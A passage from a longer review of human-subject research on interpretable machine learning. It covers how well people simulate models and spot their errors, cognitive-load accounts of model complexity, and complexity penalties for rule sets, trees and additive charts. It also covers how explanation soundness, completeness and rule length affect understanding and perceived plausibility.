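People can also misjudge how much an explanation tells them. Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested 200 people in the UK on explanations of a model that classified patients as at high or low risk of a chronic disease. The model was a decision tree for about half the participants and a logistic regression for the rest. Every participant saw four types of explanation:

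- **Decision surface.** A chart of how the result changes as two of the patient's measurements vary.
- **Feature importance.** A bar chart of how much the model relies on each measurement overall.
- **Counterfactual.** A sentence describing a change in measurements that would have led to a low-risk result.
- **Model architecture.** The whole tree, or the equation with its coefficients.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. With the feature-importance chart, for example, people could check whether glucose was the most important measurement. They could not tell whether a higher body mass index would raise the predicted risk, because the chart shows how much a measurement affects the prediction but not in which direction.

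On statements that the explanation settled, people were right 85% of the time with the decision surface, 68% with feature importance, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the full model. Guessing would give 33%. On statements that it did not settle, accuracy was highest with the counterfactual, at 39%. People who did well on the settled statements were no better at recognizing what the explanation left open (p = 0.10 for the differences between groups).

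The scores partly reflect a reluctance to answer "cannot infer". That was the right answer to four of the eight statements, but people chose it fewer than two times on average, so they could have scored at most 47% on those four. With the feature-importance chart and the full model, people who wrongly drew a conclusion were more confident than those who correctly answered "cannot infer", so they were not simply unsure.

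Xuan and colleagues also argue that explanations that are easier to read are more misleading, but their evidence for this is weaker. People recognised the limits of the hard-to-read counterfactual more often than those of the two charts. But the full model was just as hard to read, and people did not recognise its limits significantly more often than those of the charts. The study also tested only four types of explanation and used different statements for each, so some of the pattern may come from the wording of the statements.

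Recognising what an explanation leaves out is also different from recognising that a model is wrong. The apartment model's visible coefficients showed fully how it reached its price, so the knowledge missing for recognising its errors was about apartments.

### Measuring both abilities in one study

*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) reports a small preliminary study of 42 people that measured how well they understood a model, identified its errors and made accurate predictions. Participants predicted hourly bike rentals with the help of an additive model and a chart of how each feature affected its predictions. The researchers deliberately trained the model on too little data, so it had visible faults, such as predicting more rentals in high winds.

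Participants first worked through 16 examples with the charts and feedback on the true number of rentals. The model was accurate on eight examples and inaccurate on the other eight. After making predictions for new cases, participants answered eight questions about how the model behaved and eight about where it was most wrong. The correct answers to the second set were the ranges of a feature where the model differed most from a model trained on all the data.

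| Measure | Average result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the model's behaviour | 48% correct | 20% by chance |
| Questions about where it was wrong | 33% correct | 17% by chance |
| Average error in predicting rentals | 99 bikes | 121 bikes for the model alone |

If people guessed whenever they didn't know an answer, these scores mean that they knew about 35% of the answers about the model's behaviour and 20% of those about its errors. The two sets of questions may not have been equally hard, and the averages do not show whether the people who understood the model best also found the most errors.

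Unlike the Mechanical Turk participants in the apartment study, these participants did better than their model. They had several advantages. The researchers told them that the model was flawed, showed them many of its errors, chose a subject where common sense helps, and paid a bonus for accuracy. Every participant saw the charts of the model's workings, so the study cannot show whether the charts helped. Kruschel and colleagues say that people may have relied on what they knew about cycling, or learned a few rules of thumb, without understanding the model. Their planned full study will include a black-box condition.

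*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) isolates the effect of an explanation more directly by showing people an AI system's prediction first and its explanation afterwards. When the prediction was wrong, the 27 participants were correct 33.67% of the time both before and after reading the explanation. When the prediction was right, their accuracy fell from 64.81% to 62.04%. The study had only 206 pairs of answers and could have missed a moderate benefit, but its results don't suggest that explanations help most when the system is wrong.

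A person can simulate a model accurately and still have the wrong idea of how it works. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), some participants who predicted an AI system's decisions accurately still described its rule incorrectly. A wrong rule can give the right answers on the cases in a test and fail on others, most likely unusual ones.

Some research uses simulation scores to approximate how useful explanations would be to people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), for example, trains a second model to predict the first one's outputs from its explanations, and uses the second model's success as the measure. The paper justifies this by citing earlier work in which simulation scores rose with people's ratings of usefulness. In the apartment experiments, however, the presentation that was easiest to simulate did not lead people to better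 decisions on typical cases, and seeing the coefficients it displayed made them worse at correcting a serious error.

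## Mental effort and its trade against accuracy

Longer sums, extra rules and deeper paths make people slower at simulating a model, less accurate or both. Psychologists have several explanations for this, which differ on which parts of a model should be hard to simulate. The differences matter to developers because simpler models are often less accurate, and developers need to know which simplifications are worth the loss.

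### How many things people can hold in mind

Working memory holds information for the few seconds a person is using it. In 1956 Miller put its capacity at about seven items. In 2001 the psychologist Nelson Cowan argued that the capacity is about four when people can't silently repeat the items or group them into larger ones.

Neither number directly limits the size of a model. A person with the model on screen can look up any line again, so they need to remember only what the screen doesn't show, such as their place and any intermediate results. In a regression, they need to remember a running total and the product they are working on, whether there are two terms or eight. In a decision tree, they need to remember little more than the current box. Extra terms and tests therefore add steps, but not much to remember at any one moment.

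With named concepts, however, a reader who has worked out that an alien counts as "windy" must remember this while searching for the rule that uses the word. With five concepts, they may have five results to remember, which is more than Cowan's limit. If memory were the main difficulty, response times should climb steeply around the fourth or fifth concept. Lage and colleagues tested one, three and five concepts in their alien experiments, but they assumed in their analysis that each concept added the same amount of time, so they could not detect a steeper climb.

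### Logical length, related variables and visual search

Jacob Feldman reported in 2000 that people have more trouble learning a concept when the shortest logical formula for it is longer. For example, "big and red, or big and not red" has four terms but reduces to "big", so it should be easy to learn. "Big and red, or small and not red" also has four terms but can't be shortened, so it should be hard. Lage and colleagues inferred that people would need more time for decision sets with more complex logic. However, Feldman's participants learned concepts from examples, while the reader of a decision set has the rule in front of them.

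In a 2005 experiment on how many variables people can relate to one another at once, Graeme Halford and colleagues asked people to interpret graphs in which the effect of each variable depended on the others. People became slower and less accurate when the number of variables rose from three to four, and with five they did no better than chance. This limit applies only when people have to consider the variables together, so a reader can still work through a long sum one term at a time.

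In Anne Treisman and Garry Gelade's 1980 theory of visual search, a red letter among green ones stands out at once, however many green ones there are. Finding a red X among green Xs and red Os takes longer, because no single property picks it out and people have to check the items one by one. By analogy, someone reading a decision set may have to check every line that mentions one of the alien's features.

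The accounts lead to different expectations about a model that stays on screen.

| Account | More features in a sum | More rules | Naming a concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited memory (Miller, Cowan) | Little harder | Little harder | Easier, since one name replaces several conditions |
| Logical length (Feldman) | No direct prediction | Harder if the shortest equivalent formula grows | No difference, since the logic is the same |
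| Related variables (Halford) | Little harder, since people can add one term at a time | Little harder, since each rule stands alone | Easier, since one name stands for several variables |
| Item-by-item search (Treisman and Gelade) | Slower, with more values to find | Slower, mainly for lines that mention the case | Slower, since the name is another thing to find |

The results on decision sets fit the search account best. In the 2019 experiments, naming the concepts made people 8 to 13 seconds slower, and only the search account predicts a delay. It also explains why extra lines added little time in those experiments, which kept the number of mentions of the alien's features the same. Finally, it explains why the estimated effect of repeating a feature was positive in both the 2018 and 2019 studies, though often too small to be significant. But the fit is only approximate, because Treisman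 and Gelade's participants looked for shapes and colours, which takes a fraction of a second, whereas people working through rules have to read words and combine conditions.

Simulation errors roughly doubled when a visible regression grew from two features to eight. None of the accounts explains this, and the number and awkwardness of the arithmetic steps is a simpler explanation. With trees, a longer path slowed people more than extra leaves did, which also suggests that steps matter. The alien experiments didn't test Feldman's theory, because they never compared rules of equal length that differed in how far a reader could shorten them.

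Memory matters more when people can't see the model. Bin Rawshan and colleagues found that people simulated a tree less accurately from memory than when it was on the screen. Miller's and Cowan's limits are therefore most relevant to models that people have to memorize, such as a rule of thumb that a doctor uses at the bedside.

### Measuring effort

Cognitive load is the demand a task places on a person's limited working memory and attention. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they infer it from response times, ratings or performance on a second task.

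Response time is easy to record, but it depends on how cautious people are as well as how hard they are working. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 260 people up to 75 visual puzzles in which they had to work out a rule from examples and apply it. People thought for longer about harder puzzles, but as the session went on they began their answers sooner and became slightly less accurate. If a simulation study always showed the largest model last, this speeding up could hide some of how hard that model is to simulate.

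Researchers can have people rate how demanding a task was. The best-known scale is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Ratings can reveal strain that doesn't show up in response times, but people need something to compare the task with. In the alien experiments, each participant rated several versions of the rules, and the ratings mostly followed the response times. Abdul and colleagues showed each participant only one set of charts. Ratings of mental effort averaged 5.77 out of 7 and did not differ significantly between groups, although one group took longer to read its charts. The researchers suggest that everyone found the task demanding and that nobody could compare one version with another.

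A single rating of mental effort can also hide differences between parts of a task. *Less or More* (2025), a study of explanations for recommendations on very small devices, asked separately about reading the explanations, understanding the recommendations and deciding whether to accept them. Structured explanations lowered the rated load of reading but had no significant effect on the other two.

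In a secondary-task experiment, people do something else while they simulate the model, such as pressing a key when they hear a tone or remembering a string of digits. If a larger model takes up more of their attention, they will respond to the tone more slowly or forget more digits. This can reveal extra effort even when people simulate the larger model as quickly and accurately as a smaller one. However, the second task may push people into shortcuts, and responses to a tone may not reflect effort that is mainly visual. The experiments on features, rules and trees relied on time, accuracy and ratings, so they can't show directly whether larger models fill up working memory or only take more steps.

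Low cognitive load may also just mean that people gave up. *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load* (Herm, 2023) recorded both cognitive load and task performance for 271 prospective physicians.

### Putting a price on complexity

A developer can train a model to be simple as well as accurate by adding a penalty on complexity, called a regularizer. Training then looks for the model M with the lowest value of

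L(M) + λC(M)

where L is the prediction loss (how wrong the model is), C is its complexity and λ is a weight chosen by the developer. Suppose one decision set has 5 rules and makes 12 errors per 100 cases, while another has 20 rules and makes 9. If L counts errors per 100 cases and C counts rules, the totals are as follows.

| Weight λ | 5 rules, 12 errors | 20 rules, 9 errors | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
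| 0.1 | 12 + 0.5 = 12.5 | 9 + 2 = 11 | 20 rules |
| 0.2 | 12 + 1 = 13 | 9 + 4 = 13 | Tie |
| 0.3 | 12 + 1.5 = 13.5 | 9 + 6 = 15 | 5 rules |

The weight sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for a simpler model. At a weight of 0.2, the developer will accept one more error per 100 cases in return for removing five rules. The right weight depends on how serious errors are and how much people need to follow the model's reasoning, so it can't be determined from the data.

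The developer also has to decide what C should count. Suppose two decision sets are equally accurate, but the first has nine lines and one intermediate concept, and the second has five lines and three concepts. If C counts lines and concepts equally, the totals are 10 and 8, so the developer would choose the second. But in the alien experiments, each line added about 1 second and each concept about 6. At those rates, the lines and concepts add about 15 seconds in the first set and 23 in the second, so a developer who penalised time would choose the first. Every penalty can reduce accuracy, so Lage and colleagues ran their experiments to find which kinds of complexity slow people down and penalise only those. The times are rough, though, because the experiments added lines and concepts in different ways.

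### Training rule sets to be short

Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, trained a set of rules using seven weighted goals. Two keep the set concise by favouring fewer rules and fewer conditions in each. Two more discourage rules that apply to the same cases, and another favours having at least one rule for every possible outcome. The last two promote accuracy by discouraging rules that cover cases with a different outcome from the one they predict, and by rewarding the set for covering as many cases correctly as possible.

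The researchers chose the weights by searching for the most accurate set within fixed limits, which included a maximum of 15 rules and an average of at most 10 conditions per rule. They set these limits themselves rather than deriving them from tests of what people could follow.

The researchers then removed parts of the objective to see how each one affected accuracy. They used the records of about 150,000 patients, each with one of six diseases. They measured accuracy with AUC, which reflects how well a model separates cases with different outcomes (50 is chance and 100 is perfect).

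| Training goal | AUC | Rules | Average conditions per rule | Overlap between rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven goals | 61.19 | 12 | 3.17 | 0.09 |
| Without conciseness | 63.64 | 14 | 6.88 | 0.04 |
| Without the limit on overlap | 61.02 | 11 | 3.54 | 0.16 |

Favoring conciseness lowered AUC by about 2.5 points. Without that preference, the rule set did nearly as well as a random forest, which scored 63.92, but it contained about 96 conditions instead of 38. Penalizing overlap did not measurably lower AUC, so a developer could keep that penalty even though the evidence that repeated terms slow people down is weak. Conciseness and low overlap can also conflict, because rules with more conditions apply to fewer cases and so overlap less.

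In the user study by Lakkaraju and colleagues, 47 students in a data-mining course received either the decision set or a decision list, in which each rule applies only if none of the rules above it does. The set had 12 rules and the list had 11, so the study did not test what people gained from conciseness. Students judged whether some facts about a patient were enough to be certain of a diagnosis. Those with the set were right 97% of the time and took 28 seconds per question, compared with 82% and 36 seconds for those with the list. Students also described in writing which patients the model would diagnose with a given disease, and 81% of descriptions based on the set were correct, compared with 17% of those based on the list.

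The third rule in a list may show only two conditions, but a reader must also check that the first two rules do not apply. In the researchers' example, this raises the number of conditions to consider from two to six. A penalty on the number of rules is therefore a poor measure of effort unless it also reflects how the rules depend on one another.

### Choosing a model by how fast people use it

Instead of guessing which formula best reflects human effort, a developer could measure the effort while choosing the model. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*. A prior is a preference among models that the developer states before looking at the data. The method looks for the model M with the highest value of

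p(X|M) × p(M)

where p(X|M) measures how well the model fits the data X and p(M) is the prior. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, −log p(X|M) − log p(M), which is a loss plus a penalty. In this study, the prior depended on people's average response time when they simulated the model, with faster models scoring higher.

Timing people on every possible model would be impractical, so the researchers worked in stages. They first trained 500 decision trees on each data set, all above a minimum accuracy. The minimum was 95% for classifying mushrooms as edible or poisonous, where a tree could reach 100%, and 80% for predicting from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, where a tree could reach 83%. Choosing a simpler tree could therefore lower accuracy by at most about five percentage points on the mushroom data and three on the census data. They then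 timed machine-learning researchers on eight questions about one tree and used the results to predict response times for similar trees.

The method subtracts the uncertainty of each prediction from the predicted time and tests the tree with the lowest result. If it predicts 20 seconds for one tree, give or take 2, and 22 seconds for another, give or take 6, the results are 18 and 16. It therefore tests the second tree, which might be much faster. The researchers repeated this for ten rounds.

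Response times fell over the ten rounds on both data sets. Practice explains little of this, since one person who took the same quiz ten times became only about 2 seconds faster. The method settled on trees with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths for the mushroom data, but on trees with the fewest features for the census data. A developer who had penalised only the number of nodes might therefore have chosen a tree with slower response times for the census data.

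This suggests that the best measure of simplicity varies, but each result comes from a single run that tested only a few of the 500 trees. The display may also have favoured trees with few features, because it listed only the values a tree used, so those trees had shorter lists. The final models were about as fast to use as those the best simple measure would have picked. The user tests were therefore useful mainly because nobody knew in advance which measure that would be.

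The score also doesn't measure how accurately people simulate the model, so a tree that led them to answer quickly but wrongly could do well. Response times vary greatly between people, and in pilot studies on Mechanical Turk the variation was too large for the method to be worth its cost. The researchers instead used a small group who answered questions about every model in the run.

### Counting chunks in charts

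Abdul and colleagues based their penalty on research into how people read graphs. Their system, COGAM, simplifies additive models. It can show a feature's contribution as a curve, replace the curve with a straight line, or drop the feature.

The researchers divided each curve into "visual chunks" wherever it changes direction, so a curve that rises, falls and rises again has three. They used the reading-time study described earlier to compare the effort needed to read different charts. In their final equation, a straight-line graph takes as much effort as 1.8 chunks of a curve, and a bar in a shared chart as much as 1.2. The paper prints 0.69 for the bar, which seems to be its effort relative to a straight-line graph. One three-chunk curve and four bars would count as about 8 chunks, and twelve bars as about 15. If a single curve carries as much information as several bars, a model with curves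 can be both more accurate and quicker to read.

The reading times only partly support counting chunks as a measure of effort. The equation explained about a third of the variation in the logarithm of reading time. When the number of curved graphs stayed the same, each additional chunk was associated with about 7% less reading time, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Extra chunks appear to increase reading time in the final equation only because they usually come with extra graphs. Abdul and colleagues suggest that people take in several parts of a curve together. Their charts also had a nearly fixed number of chunks per curve, which makes it hard to separate the effect of chunks from that of graphs. The number of curved graphs may be a better guide to effort than the number of bends.

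COGAM produces many versions of a model, and a developer can pick one that balances load and accuracy. On two of four data sets, the researchers found versions that were about as accurate as the fully curved model and, by their own measure of load, about as easy to read as the simple linear one. On a data set of house prices in Ames, Iowa, the linear model was slightly more accurate than the curved one, so the curves were unnecessary.

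In a test of the charts, nearly 400 participants each saw one of three models of Boston house prices. One used only bars, one only curves and one a mixture. Participants read the bars and the mixture faster than the curves and recalled them more accurately afterwards. But when they got the charts back and estimated how much the price would change if one feature changed, their errors were smallest with the curves, larger with the mixture and largest with the bars.

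The easiest charts to read and remember were therefore the hardest to use for this question, partly because they required more arithmetic. With a curve, a person can read off the contribution before and after the change, but with a bar they must multiply the change by a number. One participant complained that this left "a large portion of the math" to them. A penalty on reading time does not account for this later work. Nielsen makes a related point about interface design in *Cognitive Load Is a Budget, Not an Enemy*, that the effort people put into learning a product benefits them each time they use it again.

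### Adding detail only for unusual cases

COGAM uses one level of detail for every case. Bo and colleagues tried to reduce effort by giving people a simple explanation for ordinary houses and adding detail only for large ones. Their explanation of a random forest's house prices starts with a base coefficient for each feature. For a house under 2,500 square feet, each 1,000 square feet adds $95,000 to the price. For a larger house, the explanation raises that coefficient by $120,000, so each 1,000 square feet adds $215,000.

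A penalty keeps the increments few and small. Training minimises

Σ(e − m)² + λΣ|Δw|

where e is the explanation's price for a house, m is the forest's price and each Δw is an increment. This kind of penalty tends to push small increments all the way to zero, and a zero increment gives people nothing new to learn. The cost is a slightly worse match to the forest. The explanation with increments differed from the forest's prices by an average of $53,800, compared with $48,500 for two separate sets of coefficients and $68,400 for a single set.

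The researchers also trained the same kinds of formula directly on sale prices, to find out how much accuracy would be lost by replacing the forest with a simple model. The forest's prices were off by $132,500 on average. The formula with increments was off by $139,800, about 6% more, and the single set by $145,100, about 10% more.

In the user study, 160 people each worked with one of four explanations: the single set, the two separate sets, the base with increments, or a "local" explanation with new coefficients for every house. For each of 30 houses, they first guessed the explanation's price and the forest's price with the coefficients hidden. They then saw the coefficients and the explanation's price, guessed the forest's price again, and learned the answer.

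| Measure | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Time per house, coefficients hidden | 46.8 s with the single set or increments | 55.7 s with two separate sets or local explanations |
| Error in guessing the forest's price, coefficients hidden | $270,100 with the single set | $172,600 with the other three |
| The same, coefficients visible | $145,100 with the single set | $66,000 with the other three |
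| Error in guessing the explanation's price, coefficients hidden | $134,200 with two separate sets or increments | $231,600 with the single set or local explanations |

People with increments were as fast as those with the single set and simulated the forest as accurately as those with two separate sets. This is good evidence that an explanation can be more detailed without taking longer to use. The evidence that increments are easier to remember is weaker, because people recalled the formula's fixed amount slightly better with increments than with two separate sets, but not significantly so. The groups also did not differ in how easy they found the task.

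The last row of the table is surprising. The single set had the fewest numbers to remember, and the researchers expected people to reproduce its prices best. Instead, people who learned it did much worse than people who learned two sets. One possible reason is that participants saw the forest's price after every house and earned bonuses for guessing that price rather than the explanation's. The single set often disagreed with the forest, so the feedback may have drawn people away from the coefficients they were trying to learn.

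Even the better groups made large errors without the coefficients in view, averaging $172,600, or about 29% of the average house price. The participants were also a select group, since another 336 people failed the screening, and the median session lasted 96 minutes. The study divided the houses only once, by size. Each further division would add coefficients to learn, and Bo and colleagues expect this to make the explanation harder to use.

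People saw the houses in random order, so they encountered exceptions from the start. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether it helps to teach the ordinary cases first and the exceptions later.

Several recent papers recommend another kind of staging, in which people see a short explanation and open more detail if they want it. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) bases this advice on accounts from users, who often read only the first sentence of a long text, and from experts, who described explanations as information overload. *Precision Proactivity* (2025) recommends it for long answers from AI assistants, so that optional examples and special cases do not distract people from their task. Here readers choose whether to see more detail, whereas the increments appear automatically when a house is large. A reader who does not know that a case is unusual may have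 no reason to ask for more.

*Less or More* partly tests adapting explanations to the situation. Participants rated their understanding of the recommendations about equally whether explanations were unstructured, structured and always visible, or structured and shown adaptively. Both structured versions took less effort to read than the unstructured one. However, participants judged recommendations and did not have to predict what the system would recommend next.

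## When larger models or fuller explanations are understood better

Extra rules and longer paths slow people down, but an explanation can also be too short to teach people how a system works. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) explained a music recommender to people in varying amounts of detail. The people given the fullest explanations understood the system most accurately, although the researchers had expected a medium amount of detail to work best because the fullest explanations might overload people.

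### Soundness and completeness

Kulesza and colleagues distinguished an explanation's soundness, which is how truthful each part of it is about the system, from its completeness, which is how much of the system it covers. For the earlier rule "If coughing and feverish, then antibiotics", the statement "the model checks whether the patient is coughing" is sound but incomplete. The statement "if coughing, then antibiotics" is unsound, because the model does not recommend antibiotics for a coughing patient without a fever.

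The short, unsound rule is easier to apply because it has one condition instead of two. Suppose that 50 out of 100 patients are coughing and 30 of those also have a fever. The model recommends antibiotics for the 30 with both symptoms, and the short rule recommends them for all 50 who are coughing, so they disagree about 20 patients. Someone who applies the short rule correctly 98% of the time will match the model for about 79 patients. That total is 98% of the 80 on whom the rule and the model agree, plus 2% of the other 20, for whom misapplying the rule gives the model's answer. Someone who applies the full rule correctly only 92% of the time will match the model for 92 patients.

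People would therefore score higher with the short rule (98% to 92%) if a study compared their answers with the explanation, but higher with the full rule (92% to 79%) if it compared them with the model.

### A music recommender explained in four ways

After each participant named five artists, the recommender searched the records of about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm for the 15 with the most similar taste, and picked 20 more artists that those 15 users had listened to. Then 100 decision trees voted on whether the participant would like each of those artists' popular songs, using features such as tempo and energy.

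The researchers varied soundness by changing how they explained the vote. The most truthful version showed a sample of the real trees, the medium one showed a single tree trained to imitate all 100, and the least truthful one showed a test of a single feature. They varied completeness by showing 5, 10 or 15 of the similar listeners, and by including or leaving out the system's confidence in each song and a flow chart of the whole process.

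The 17 participants, none of whom had a background in computer science, listened to up to eight recommended songs, said why they thought the system had chosen each one, and answered questions at the end. The researchers scored each person's mental model, their picture of how the system works, by subtracting the number of incorrect statements from the number of correct ones and converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10.

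| Soundness | Completeness | Mental models | Trust in the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Three of the four best scores | Highest |
| Medium | Medium | Mostly among the lowest scores | In between |
| High | Low | Among the worst | In between |
| Low | High | Second-best average | The three lowest ratings |

People in the two high-completeness groups averaged 5.5 correct mentions of the song features and 4.6 incorrect mentions. People in the other two groups averaged 4.3 correct mentions and 6.3 incorrect ones.

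Kulesza and colleagues conclude that completeness matters more than soundness. However, the two high-completeness groups differed only in soundness, and the group with truthful explanations did better. Truthfulness may therefore have helped people who also had an overview of the system. But people who saw the real trees expressed uncertainty or asked for more details about twice as often as the others. They also looked at the flow chart less often, perhaps because the trees took up their attention.

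Each group had only four or five people, so one or two unusual participants could have produced any of these differences. The scoring may also have favoured fuller explanations, because people who had seen the flow chart had more true statements to repeat. Participants did not have to predict whether the system would recommend a particular song, and they could not have done so from a sheet showing four of the 100 trees. The study is therefore evidence about how people form a correct picture of a system, which is a different ability from simulating it.

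A complete explanation did not guarantee that people understood the system correctly either. Participants all received a full list of the features the system used, yet every one of them at some point assumed that it used something else, such as the singer's tone of voice. One person read the list several times and still asked whether the computer took the lyrics into account.

Simplifying the explanation also made some people suspicious. One participant who saw the single-feature version could not understand why loudness kept appearing in the explanations but energy never did. People in that group correctly judged their explanations to be unsound, but wrongly thought they were incomplete too. The group still rated the benefits of the explanations, relative to the effort, more than three times as favourably as the two groups with less complete explanations did.

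### Changing the truthfulness but not the length

In the recommender study, the less truthful explanations were also simpler. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, by Baer, Zhang and colleagues, separates truthfulness from simplicity. In its experiment, 200 people predicted whether a simulated AI system would put a jagged line in class A or class B. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley, and random bumps of similar size made that stretch hard to spot. A coloured band marked the part of the line the system had supposedly used.

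The band looked the same in all four groups, but in three groups the researchers shifted it partly off the right place. Participants practiced on 20 lines with feedback, predicted the class of 20 more without feedback, and then described the pattern they thought the system used.

| Overlap between the band and the right place | Correct predictions | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
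| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would get 50% right. People given the two least truthful versions did clearly worse than those given the fully correct one, and none of them got more than 75% right. It is unclear whether an overlap of 85% lowers accuracy, because accuracy with that version could plausibly be anywhere from 15 percentage points lower to 2 points higher than with the fully correct one.

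Soundness therefore affects simulation even when length stays the same, at least when people have no other knowledge to rely on. But many people did poorly with fully correct bands too. Scores in that group clustered either near chance or at the high end, and the researchers do not know why. This may be because the explanation was sound but incomplete. It showed people where to look but not that they should look for a peak or a valley, so they had to work out that part of the rule from the feedback.

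People's ratings of their own understanding were a poor guide to which explanations had worked, because they were related to prediction accuracy only in the group with fully correct explanations. Someone misled by a shifted band could feel as sure that they understood the system as someone who did.

### Removing details and grouping them

*The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026) tested two ways of simplifying an explanation. In one of its examples, a flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, needs water and has a head larger than its leaves. A flower needs water if it grows in water or mud.

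If every flower being considered has spiky leaves, an explanation can leave out the spikes without changing any answer. The researchers call this method removal. Their other method, clustering, groups details that lead to the same result. For a flower that grows in water, the full explanation mentions only water, while the clustered one mentions "water or mud".

For each type of organism (flower, mushroom and cactus), participants studied two explained examples and then classified six new ones without explanations. One group saw full explanations, and the other three saw explanations simplified by removal, by clustering or by both. Clustering significantly improved accuracy, and removal significantly reduced response time.

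The time saving fits the other evidence that extra conditions slow people down. The gain in accuracy is harder to attribute to simplicity, because a clustered explanation contains more information about the rule. For example, readers can learn from "water or mud" that a flower growing in mud also qualifies, which they couldn't learn from an explanation that mentions only water. Clustering may therefore have improved accuracy by making the explanation more complete.

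Removing part of an explanation is safe only for the cases the researchers had in mind. Someone who learned the scent rule without the part about spikes would give the wrong answer for a flower with smooth leaves. The shortened explanation would have the same fault as the antibiotics rule without the part about fever, but nobody would notice until an unusual case came up.

### Larger models that people judged clearer

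People's opinions also provide evidence for larger models. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, by Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, describes a 2011 survey in which Hiva Allahyari and Niklas Lavesson showed 100 students pairs of models and asked which they found more understandable. The models were decision trees and rule sets, trained on one data set about labour agreements and another about fitting contact lenses.

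The students judged the larger models more understandable on the labour data but the smaller ones more understandable on the contact-lens data. Allahyari and Lavesson had expected the students to know more about labour agreements than about contact lenses. They suggest that extra steps and attributes can make a decision clearer to someone who knows the subject but give other readers more unfamiliar material to absorb.

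This explanation is plausible, but comparing two data sets cannot establish it, because they differ in more than familiarity. The models also came from several learning algorithms, so a larger model could differ from a smaller one in format as well as size. Most importantly, the survey recorded which models students judged understandable, so it did not show that they could apply the larger models faster or more accurately.

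Experts sometimes prefer models or explanations that include more attributes. In a 1993 study by Igor Kononenko, medical experts rejected rules from a decision tree because they were too short. They preferred a model that listed a weight for every attribute and separated the evidence for a diagnosis from the evidence against it. In 2003, Dragan Gamberger and Nada Lavrač added "supporting factors" to short medical rules, which were attributes that the rule did not use but that differed between patients with and without the disease. Medical experts found the rules more plausible with these additions.

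In a 2014 position paper on comprehensible classification models, Alex Freitas argued against using size as the only criterion for comprehensibility. A very small model may predict well but leave out information that an expert needs. For example, a doctor may want to know whether a patient's other symptoms fit the diagnosis, even when one test result is enough to predict it. If comprehensibility is measured by counting rules or conditions, a model scores better for leaving those symptoms out.

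Rules of the same length can also differ in how readily experts accept them, because size doesn't measure what the conditions mean. Freitas reviewed work on monotonicity constraints, which require a model's output to move in the direction experts expect as an input changes. In a 2001 study, experts accepted rules that met these constraints more readily than rules that did not. The eight-feature apartment model would break such a constraint because its coefficient for total rooms is negative.

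These objections don't imply that experts would simulate the larger model faster. Experts may be willing to spend longer on a model if it gives them what they need to check its conclusion.

### Longer rules that sound more convincing

Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish people's ability to use a model from their preference for it. They call one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. Their five experiments, published in 2020, tested only plausibility.

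Two rules for identifying poisonous mushrooms illustrate the difference. The first classifies a mushroom as poisonous if it smells foul, and it covers 2,160 poisonous mushrooms in the data and no edible ones. The second, from another algorithm, covers 2,192 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones, but it has five conditions: a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, a single ring and a silky stalk above the ring. The researchers thought the longer rules looked more convincing. A reader needs one check to apply the first rule and up to five to apply the second.

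In the first experiment, online workers judged which rule in each of 158 pairs was more plausible and how strongly they preferred it. The rules in each pair were about equally accurate and covered similar numbers of cases. The researchers measured the link between rule length and preference with Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1. A positive value means that people tended to prefer the longer rule.

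| Subject of the rules | Pairs | Judgments | Kendall's τ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | < 0.001 |
| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | 0.226 |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | 0.837 |

People preferred longer rules on two subjects and showed no clear preference on the others. The strongest result comes from only ten pairs of mushroom rules. The analysis treated every judgment as independent, although many people judged several pairs, so the evidence is probably weaker than the p-values suggest.

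One possible cause is that people misread the word "and". In logic, each condition added with "and" narrows a rule, but in ordinary speech "and" can widen a group. For example, someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party isn't inviting only people who are both. Readers who understand a rule this way may think extra conditions make it apply to more cases.

To test this, the researchers repeated the experiment with screening questions in which one rule had conditions that could not all be true at once. Among people who passed, the preference for longer rules about cities disappeared (τ = −0.03). For mushrooms, it fell only to 0.28, a drop that could easily be due to chance. The new questions also screened out far more people, with 44% failing in the mushroom task compared with 13% before. The screening may therefore have removed careless participants as well as those who misread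 "and".

Misreading "and" is related to the conjunction fallacy, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated with a description of a woman called Linda. Most people thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge probability by resemblance, and the description made Linda sound like a feminist. By the same reasoning, extra conditions could make a rule more convincing if they match a reader's idea of a poisonous mushroom.

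Fürnkranz and colleagues also collected ratings of how relevant each condition seemed. On three of the four subjects, people tended to prefer the rule whose most relevant condition had the higher rating. A longer rule has more chances to include a condition that a reader finds persuasive, even if the others add nothing.

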